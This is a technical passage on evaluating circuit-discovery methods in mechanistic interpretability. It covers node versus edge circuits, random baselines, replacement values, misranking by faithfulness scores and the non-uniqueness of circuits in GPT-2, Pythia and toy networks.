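Node methods score poorly in *MIB*. On IOI in GPT-2, the distance from the full model's behaviour (CMD) was 0.36 for attribution patching on nodes and 0.03 for the same method on edges. *MIB* suggests that node circuits do badly because each node counts as so many edges. Some of those edges have no effect but are still counted, so the scores exaggerate the disadvantage by an unknown amount.

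Haider and colleagues also mask neurons inside MLP blocks. The formula has no obvious way to count these neurons, because they are not part of the vector that travels along an edge.

### Drawing the random baseline

A random baseline must choose from the same candidates as the method under test. Random nodes and random edges are very different baselines even when the circuits are equally large. In the node circuit above, replacing the ten heads with random heads from the same layers still gives a connected circuit, because every kept head reads from the embedding and writes to the output. A random set of 193 edges is usually not connected. If each edge is kept with probability $p = 193/32{,}491$, the expected number of complete paths from the embedding to the output is

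$$p\,(1+36p)^{12}(1+p)^{12} \approx 0.065$$

The two brackets cover a path's options in each layer, where it can skip the attention or enter it through one of 36 inputs, and then skip or enter the MLP block. The factor $p$ in front is for the last edge, into the output. At most about 7% of such random sets therefore carry any signal from input to output, so a node method could easily beat this baseline without having found anything.

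The random baseline in *MIB* gives every edge a random score, even when the benchmark is evaluating node methods. A baseline of random nodes would show more clearly what those methods contribute. For sparse edge circuits, it also makes sense to reject random sets that leave the output unconnected.

The random circuits should match the real one in composition as well as size. Of 200 random edges in the coarsest graph, about 85 lead into attention, so the set expands to about 3,180 edges in the finest graph. The earlier circuit has 150 edges into attention and expands to 5,450. A researcher can avoid this mismatch by drawing as many random edges of each type as the real circuit contains.

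### Testing by source or by edge

Even on a shared graph, the test can turn an edge circuit into a node circuit. Of the two tests that Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish, edge-level evaluation preserves only the selected edges. Source-level evaluation also preserves every other outgoing edge of their source nodes. With $E$ for all edges of the model, it preserves

$$\{(u,v)\in E : (u,w)\in\mathcal{C}\ \text{for some } w\}$$

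A source-level test can preserve many more edges than a method selected. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, a first-layer head has 392 outgoing edges in this study's graph. If a method selected only one of them, a source-level test would also preserve the other 391.

The group compared circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the final five, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

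The group drew the words from four frequency bands, based on how often each word occurs in Pythia's training data. For a control condition, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to frequency. They generated three datasets for each condition and ran ACDC on each, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. Within a model, they used the same ablation threshold for all conditions.

The table shows edge-level results averaged over these circuits. Overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one.

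| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, same band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

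Pythia-70m's circuits have low accuracy because the model itself answers only 30% to 67% of prompts correctly, depending on the band.

To compare edge-level and source-level evaluation, the group tested a core of the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. Depending on the model, the core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest, where source-level evaluation made an incomplete circuit with an accuracy of about 0.12 appear to have an accuracy of about 0.97.

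The 85-point gap is most relevant to small or partial circuits, such as the part that two methods have in common. The error for a whole circuit should be smaller. In the four larger models, every complete circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level, which leaves much less room for a source-level test to inflate the score.

Source-level scores are not always higher than edge-level scores. When Miller and colleagues tested the manual IOI circuit, edge ablation recovered substantially more of the logit difference than node ablation. Node ablation may have recovered less because it preserves extra edges, which can carry signals that lower the score of the correct name. A researcher therefore cannot correct a source-level score by subtracting a fixed amount.

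### Different edges, similar performance

ACDC chose partly different edges in Pythia for different word-frequency bands, but the resulting circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialised for rare or common words but perform similarly across bands.

Repeated searches within one band gave a similar result. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for a band. Yet across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another dataset from the same band averaged 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own dataset. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuits in every model except the smallest.

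In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The group attributes the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. That is plausible, but it means the circuits are not fully interchangeable.

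One of their main tests also needs careful reading, because edges described as specific to one band improved accuracy on other bands too. The test added these edges to the core and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4b, the gain was 0.756 on the same band and 0.733 on the others, compared with 0.010 for the same number of random edges. Across models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band.

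However, in every model the same-band gain equals the gap between the core and the full circuit, while the paper reports elsewhere that edges selected in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added all the circuit's edges outside the core, including those shared by several bands. The result still supports the finding that whole circuits transfer, but it provides little evidence about edges specific to one band.

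A positive control makes the finding more convincing. The group trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also transferred almost perfectly, whereas the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are as separate as these.

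The group repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, with another 75 circuits. Circuits again did nearly as well on other bands as on their own. The same-band advantage was 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points and was statistically significant only in Pythia-410m.

They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the transferred content in at least 94% of cases. This result is weaker evidence for a common mechanism, because they made the swap in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24, where the stream may already contain the answer.

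### What overlap scores can show

The Pythia results make it hard to infer a difference in mechanism from low overlap. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different bands had an overlap of 0.366, only slightly lower than the 0.385 between two searches on the same band. Most of the apparent difference comes from ACDC choosing among edges that can substitute for each other. A comparison of two methods therefore needs repeated runs of each to show how much overlap to expect when only the sample changes.

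Circuit size also affects overlap. Two random circuits that each contain a share $p$ of the edges have an expected overlap of about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The chance level is 0.18 for circuits as dense as those in Pythia-70m and 0.014 for circuits as sparse as those in Pythia-1.4b. The raw overlap within a band was twice as high in the small model, but it was only about 4 times the chance level there, compared with about 27 times in the large model.

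The choice of graph can change the score even more. Suppose two circuits in GPT-2 Small's coarsest graph have 200 edges each and share 100, an overlap of 100/300 = 0.33. If the shared edges lead into attention and the others do not, converting both circuits to the finest graph gives

$$\frac{3{,}600}{3{,}600+100+100} \approx 0.95$$

If instead only the unshared edges lead into attention, the overlap is $100/(100+3{,}600+3{,}600) \approx 0.01$. So the same numbers of shared and unshared edges can look like near agreement or almost total disagreement.

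Overlap is still useful for finding stable edges. In the Pythia study, keeping only the edges that most repeated searches selected raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts at the edge level is a better way than overlap to find out whether two circuits can do the same job.

Transfer also requires that both circuits work. In the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as the ACDC circuits had accuracies of only 0.02 to 0.15. They needed two to five times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy. A comparison only at equal size therefore could not have tested whether the two methods' working circuits transfer.

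### When the replacement values differ

Two methods that search the same graph can still solve different problems if they use different replacement values. Miller and colleagues retested the manual IOI circuit, which had originally recovered 87% of the logit difference, and found that its score was sensitive to this and other testing choices. The score fell when they used activations from other prompts instead of mean activations as replacement values, and also when they ignored the circuit's specified token positions. Testing the circuit as a set of edges at those positions, which is closest to how Wang and colleagues defined it, gave a median score well above 100%.

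Even the order of averaging and dividing mattered. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives $2.5/2.5 = 100\%$, but averaging the two percentages gives $(75\%+200\%)/2 = 137.5\%$. Averages can also obscure large differences between prompts. The middle half of the individual IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

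The replacement value also changes what a failing circuit scores. In a task where Pythia-2.8b names an athlete's sport from three options, replacing everything with mean activations left an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Replacing everything with corrupted activations left 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. A circuit with 33% accuracy is therefore no better than the fully ablated model in the first test, but is better in the second. Subtracting the fully ablated model's score, as *MIB* does, corrects for this difference.

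Which circuit is correct can depend on the replacement values. In the compiled model that computes the share of "x", one edge carries only token positions, which are the same in the corrupted input. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit when activations are replaced with zeros, but not when they are replaced with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues scored all results against the circuit for zeros, which explains ACDC's low score on this model with corrupted activations. When Miller and colleagues scored results against the circuit for the replacement values used, ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered it perfectly.

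Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, but the cited experiments show that scores change, not that the ranking reverses. The benchmark of Conmy and colleagues does contain a reversal, between ACDC and HISP on IOI, but it depends on the HISP scores that already looked doubtful.

*MIB* later reported that searching with means instead of the test's corrupted activations did not improve EAP's faithfulness score on any of the 11 model-task pairs. On the InterpBench model, however, means did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. Means may therefore be a poor choice for scoring well on that faithfulness test but not for finding the right edges, though one model is too few to be sure.

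In the Pythia study, the small same-band advantage was significant with corrupted activations but not with zeros or means. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the replacement value probably caused the advantage. This is convincing for Pythia-160m, where the gain with zeros was still 0.127 on both the same band and the others. In the three larger models, zeros reduced all gains to almost nothing, so an advantage could not have shown up. With means, the advantage in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than the 0.02 to 0.03 with corrupted activations, but too variable to be significant.

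If two methods normally use different replacement values, testing both circuits with both values gives the clearest comparison. Retraining each method with both values also shows whether a low score comes from the search itself or from searching with one value and testing with another, but it doubles the number of searches.

### Keep-only and removal tests

A keep-only test and a removal test can favour different circuits even if the graph and replacement value are the same. The gates described earlier show why. The table gives the smallest number of edges needed to pass each test for a two-input gate.

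| Gate | Keep-only test | Removal test |
|---|---|---|
| AND, needs both inputs | 2 | 1 |
| OR, needs either input | 1 | 2 |

With ten redundant inputs instead of two, keeping one edge is enough to preserve the behaviour, but eliminating it requires removing all ten. A method designed for keep-only tests correctly discards nine of the edges and then fails the removal test, which is the only test Zheng and colleagues used in their comparison.

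Removal tests can also be so easy to pass that they don't distinguish between good circuits. The 75 Pythia circuits differed greatly in size and often shared fewer than half their edges, but removing the circuit left no accuracy, which is a perfect score, in 69 cases and at most 0.44% in the other six.

Like the keep-only test, the removal test can run in two directions. Miller and colleagues describe a version that starts from the corrupted prompt and restores clean activations everywhere except in the circuit. If the circuit is necessary, the model should still fail. A comparison should use the same direction for all methods.

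### A worked comparison of a node method and an edge method

Suppose a researcher compares a node method with an edge method on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The node method searches 156 heads and MLP blocks and always keeps the embedding, while the edge method searches 32,491 edges.

1. **Fix the test.** Use the same pairs of prompts, corrupted activations as replacement values in every search and test, and KL divergence from the full model as the score. Apply each circuit at all token positions.
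2. **Run both methods unchanged.** Let each choose from its own candidates, at several sizes and with several seeds.
3. **Convert the results to the finest graph.** For a node circuit, include the edges between kept nodes. In both kinds of circuit, delete edges that are not live and confirm that the output in the keep-only test stays the same.
4. **Match the sizes.** Pair each node circuit with an edge circuit that has the same number of live edges. Report the size under *MIB*'s measure too, so that readers can compare the results with the benchmark.
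5. **Test by edge and by source.** Run the keep-only and removal tests at both levels. The levels give the same result for a node circuit in the keep-only test, but not in the removal test. Once the rest of the model is running, the edges deleted in step 3 can carry information again.
6. **Draw two random baselines.** For the node method, replace each head or MLP block with a random one of the same type, from the same layer where possible. For the edge method, draw random connected circuits with the same number of live edges.

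The node circuit with ten heads from the section on size measures would give a table like this one. The sizes are exact, but the divergences are invented. A lower divergence is better in the keep-only test, while a higher divergence in the removal test means that removing the circuit did more damage.

| Circuit | Live edges | Size in *MIB* | Keep-only, by edge | Keep-only, by source | Removal, by edge | Removal, by source |
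|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node method | 193 | 3,093 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3.10 |
| Edge method | 193 | 193 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| Random nodes | 193 | 3,093 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Random edges | 193 | 193 | 2.90 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 1.90 |

A real table should also give the spread over seeds and repeat these rows for each size. The fairest comparison here is 0.35 against 0.60, because both are edge-level results with the same number of live edges. Using the source-level result of 0.15 would exaggerate the edge method's lead, because that result includes the effect of edges the method did not select. Reporting only the size as defined in *MIB* would make the node circuit look 16 times as large as the edge circuit.

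Even the fair comparison favors the edge method, because every node circuit is also a possible edge circuit. With a perfect search, the edge method could never do worse at the same number of live edges. If the node method does better anyway, it is probably because its smaller candidate set was easier to search or because the edge method overfit its training prompts.

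## Checking whether a high-scoring circuit is the model's mechanism

A fair comparison shows which circuit better reproduces the model's output in a particular test, but not whether the model computes its answers the way that circuit does. The score may rank two circuits in the wrong order, and many different circuits may score equally well.

### Misranking among circuits of equal size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two equally large circuits. Their score $F$ is the negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. Their yardstick $Q$ is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, mistakes included. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ is the share of valid years.) If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ is the other one, the score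 misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(W) > F(B)$$

They first tested edited versions of reference circuits, without using a search method. The reference circuits were published circuits for four language tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronyms) and the known circuits of ten InterpBench models. Each edit replaced between one component and 75% of the circuit's components with components from outside it. When the replacement values were activations from other prompts, KL misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the language tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. When the replacement values were zeros, KL misranked 53.4% of pairs on Greater-Than. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better KL score gave a valid year 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

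The group then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that learns a mask over edges. They ran each method 30 times per task and required it to return circuits as large as the reference circuit. The table shows how often KL misranked two circuits from the same method on the language tasks. The average loss in $Q$ for the misranked pairs, in percentage points, is in brackets.

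| Method | Other prompts' activations | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Ties count towards the total but not as misranked, so the rates are higher among untied pairs. Changing the score made little difference. With activations from other prompts, KL misranked 18.0% of all these pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probability 17.6%.

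The losses in the first column are small. The group ran each test prompt with three different replacement prompts, giving 300 runs for most tasks, so a loss of one to two points is three to six runs. Choosing the wrong circuit usually loses few points in this setting, but it can lose many more with zeros.

### Restoring the circuit's surroundings

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion, their term for how replacing everything outside a circuit also changes what the kept components receive. Suppose a kept head outputs $ab$, where $a$ arrives along a kept edge and $b$ along a removed one. In the full model, $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, so the output is 3. If the replacement prompt supplies $b = -0.5$, the output is −1, although the circuit is the same. Another circuit that depends less on such inputs may score better, even if it reproduces the model's answers less well.

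To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that KL misranked on both sets of prompts and whose $Q$ differed by at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they chose some nodes at random and gave the removed edges leading into them the values those edges carry in the full model on the same prompt. They then computed KL again. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one such restoration led KL to rank the better circuit first on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible nodes, often just one, was enough.

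This is good evidence that the surroundings affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they explain why it was wrong. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair. If a random restoration had a one in ten chance of reversing any pair's order, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed 99.5% of the time. Checking on separate prompts rules out restorations that only fit the first set, but it does not show that restorations correct rankings more often than they spoil them. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct order.

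### A yardstick that also intervenes

The reference measure $Q$ has the same weakness as the score, because the group measured it with the rest of the model's activations replaced by activations from other prompts. $F$ in the first column of the table also uses this kind of replacement. The two differ only in their prompts and in what they compare, which is whole probability distributions for $F$ and final answers for $Q$.

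That difference alone can produce a reversal. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives "Mary" 0.49 and "John" 0.51, so it changes the answer, although its KL divergence is only 0.002. Another gives "Mary" 0.90 and "John" 0.10, so it preserves the answer but has a KL divergence of 0.47. KL misranks this pair by the definition above, yet the first circuit is arguably closer to what the model does. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree, and that a circuit can match the model's outputs without containing its mechanism.

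Comparing scores with $Q$ may also make means and zeros look worse than they are, because a score is more likely to agree with $Q$ if it uses the same replacement values. Researchers could avoid this problem by ranking the edited InterpBench circuits by how many of their true edges remain, since those edges are known.

For now, a slightly lower KL is a weak reason to prefer one circuit to another of the same size. The circuit's agreement with the model's answers is worth reporting alongside KL.

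### Low-overlap circuits for one task

Even a perfect ranking would not help if several circuits tied for first place. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such ties in GPT-2. They used DiscoGP to learn masks over edges, with zeros as replacement values, and added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit $R$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

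Here $E$ contains all edges of the model and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability of keeping edge $e$. On IOI, the search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the correct name every time. They shared only 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, half as many. On eight other tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

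The group also looked for variation without the penalty, by changing details that should not matter:

| Method on IOI | What varied | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | Random seed, 20 runs | 20 of 6,560 edges in every circuit |
| ACDC, corrupted activations | Order of testing heads within a layer | 174 of 608 edges in every circuit |
| ACDC, zeros | Order of testing heads within a layer | 302 of 6,951 edges in every circuit |
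| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | Random seed | 34% for the least similar pair |
| Edge Pruning, loss on the task's answers | Random seed | 6.4% for the least similar pair |

EAP's circuits also changed when only the names in the prompts did.

Requiring an edge to appear in all 20 DiscoGP circuits is strict, since an edge that each run keeps with a probability of 90% appears in all 20 only 12% of the time. Comparing the two Edge Pruning losses is more informative. Circuits that had to match the model's whole output distribution were much more alike than circuits that only had to choose the right name, so some of the variety comes from using too weak a criterion to select the circuit.

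The smallest circuit in the study chose the correct name in 86.7% of cases with only three edges, which lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as one that lowers the scores of names it attends to. The circuit has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head should attend evenly to the whole prompt and therefore lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the circuit is only counting names. Prompts with a second mention of "Mary" would test this explanation.

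Chen and colleagues conclude that a task has no single privileged circuit, and they argue mathematically that ties between circuits are to be expected. If edges contribute roughly additively to an answer, and the answer only needs a certain margin, many different subsets of edges will reach that margin. For example, if four edges contribute 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the required total is 7, both 5 + 2 and 4 + 3 are enough. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of edges, so a large model has very many such combinations.

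*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) also finds that more than one group of neurons can be sufficient for the same behaviour.

### Counting every circuit in a toy network

In a large model, researchers can find some competing circuits but can't list them all. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list every one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the network's other neurons and connections removed, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

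For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates. A reading was valid if it was consistent with the neurons' activations throughout the circuit. They found an average of 536 valid readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

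These counts include circuits that differ only slightly, for example by one idle connection. But researchers who repeated the experiment found many perfect circuits that did not contain one another, so superfluous parts do not explain all the ties. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because some of these circuits had the same number of connections.

XOR on two inputs is also an easy task, since a circuit only has to get four cases right. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to about four. Language models do far more than that with each component, which might reduce the ambiguity. But they are also much larger, and increasing network size increased the number of explanations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the group found 3,209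 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

Two searches can also disagree because each used a limited sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this source of disagreement for EAP and its variants. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of removing an edge had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. For EAP's estimates of that effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

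Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but not enough to rank edges near the cut-off reliably. Suppose two edges have true average scores of 0.0100 and 0.0095, and each score's standard deviation equals its mean. With 100 prompts, the averages have standard errors of about 0.001. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge has the higher average in about 36% of samples. If the cut-off lies between the two, which edge the circuit includes varies from sample to sample, while edges with much higher scores are included every time.

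The group bootstrapped 100 datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, then ran EAP-IG on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. The average was about 0.80 when the group reworded the prompts instead, but that figure excludes the subject-verb agreement task, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Changing the method's settings had an even larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, one setting produced an IOI circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was only 0.07. However, these IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so we can learn little about the model's mechanism from the differences between them.

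Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the ambiguity in the toy networks. More prompts or better estimates could reduce the instability, but the ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data because several circuits can fit equally well. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this distinction. It introduces CEAP, a method whose circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's on resampled data and about as faithful, so at least part of the instability comes from EAP-IG and not from the model.

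### Samples of one redundant mechanism

Different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found Pythia circuits that differed in structure but transferred well, and suggest that a search may sample one circuit from a class of interchangeable ones. For example, ten searches on an OR gate with ten inputs could return ten circuits with no edge in common, although the gate has a single mechanism, fully described by "any of these ten inputs is enough". On this view, it is a mistake to report one sampled circuit as the whole mechanism.

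A removal test by Chen and colleagues casts doubt on their further claim that their competing circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Without the first IOI circuit, the rest of the model chose the correct name only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit worked independently of the first, the model should still have chosen the correct name. The two circuits may both depend on some of the 96 edges they share. DiscoGP also trains each mask so that the rest of the model fails without the circuit, which may favour edges whose removal disrupts everything else.

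*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test for circuits that represent whether something is alive. The researchers removed a circuit from the graph and ran EAP-IG again on what was left. They took the result as evidence that the original circuit was not just one of many equivalent sets of edges. The test is useful, but they note that a failed search does not rule out a backup that needs other prompts, another objective or many more edges.

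### Statistical tests of a finished circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, turns three common claims about circuits into statistical tests.

The equivalence test checks whether the circuit is sufficient. If the circuit works as well as the full model, each should outperform the other on about half of the prompts. Suppose the model does better on 130 of 200 prompts. If each were equally likely to do better, the expected number would be 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. The proportion is the same for 13 of 20 prompts, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 26% of the time. A circuit can therefore pass a simple version of this test because the sample is too small. It can also pass if it is far more confident than the model on half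 of the prompts and far less confident on the other half.

The independence test checks whether the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. The researcher removes the circuit and tests whether the remainder's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. If it is, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit. As in other removal tests, passing is weaker evidence than failing, because many sets of edges would pass.

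The minimality test removes edges one at a time to find unnecessary ones. With 100 edges and the usual 5% error rate, about five would give a false result by chance, so the test has to correct for the number of edges. Redundancy causes a different error, because both inputs of an OR gate look unnecessary when removed one at a time. Testing every subset, as Senthil Kumar did for the smallest condensed circuits, avoids this error, but it is possible only for very small circuits, and even a minimal circuit may be one of many.

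### Looking for the worst inputs

A circuit can score well on average and still fail completely on some prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, therefore looks for the prompts with the largest KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, using the published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the paper shows that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on certain types of ordinary input.

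The number of prompts needed depends on how rare a failure the researcher wants to catch. The chance that $n$ random prompts all miss the worst 1% is $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. After testing 299 random prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that the largest divergence seen is an upper limit for at least 99% of prompts. Covering 99.9% takes 2,995 prompts. MIB's private test set for one multiple-choice task has 50 prompts, and a random sample of that size would miss the worst 1% about 60% of the time.

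This guarantee applies only to prompts from the same source. Even unlimited samples from the original templates would not have revealed the pronoun shortcut described earlier. A large divergence can also come from an unlucky replacement prompt rather than a missing component. Rerunning the worst cases with several replacement prompts would distinguish these causes. If the failures persist, their common features may show what the circuit lacks.

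### Repeating the search

Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. Many of the Pythia circuits would fall below this threshold even though they transferred well, so a low overlap is a reason to test further but does not refute the circuit.

A common remedy is to keep only the edges that most runs select. This removes edges that were selected by chance, but it can also remove something essential. If a model needs one of three interchangeable edges and each search keeps one at random, each of the three appears in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote discards them all. The remaining edges therefore need their own keep-only test. If they fail it, restoring the edges that tend to replace one another across runs may reveal the redundant part.

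A stable result can still be systematically wrong. For example, EAP can miss both inputs of an OR gate on every sample. A second method that works differently, such as a learned mask, can reveal such omissions.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

The most direct evidence comes from using the circuit to predict how the full model will respond to an intervention not used in the search. For example, Senthil Kumar swapped the S-Inhibition Heads' output. In unmodified GPT-2 Small, the answer changed as predicted in only 64.5% of cases, so the manual account of IOI seems partly right but leaves a good part of the behaviour unexplained.

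Predictions can also help choose between circuits that tie on every other measure. The researcher sets a component shared by both circuits to the same new value in each circuit and in the full model, then compares how the outputs change. In the repeated XOR experiment, two circuits were indistinguishable on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range. When the researchers changed the values of shared neurons within their normal range, one circuit matched the full model slightly more closely. Extreme values didn't help because they pushed nearly all circuits to the same output.

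Several different explanations can pass such tests. Méloux and colleagues tested two different algorithms on their XOR network by swapping internal values between inputs. Both algorithms predicted the network's response perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons. Makelov and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an intervention can also produce the predicted answer through a normally inactive pathway. Using values from the model's normal operation makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

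A prediction is therefore most useful when it differs between candidate circuits. If the three-edge IOI circuit only counts names, it should no longer favor "Mary" when the prompt contains that name twice. If the full model still outputs "Mary" on such prompts, it cannot be relying on the count alone.
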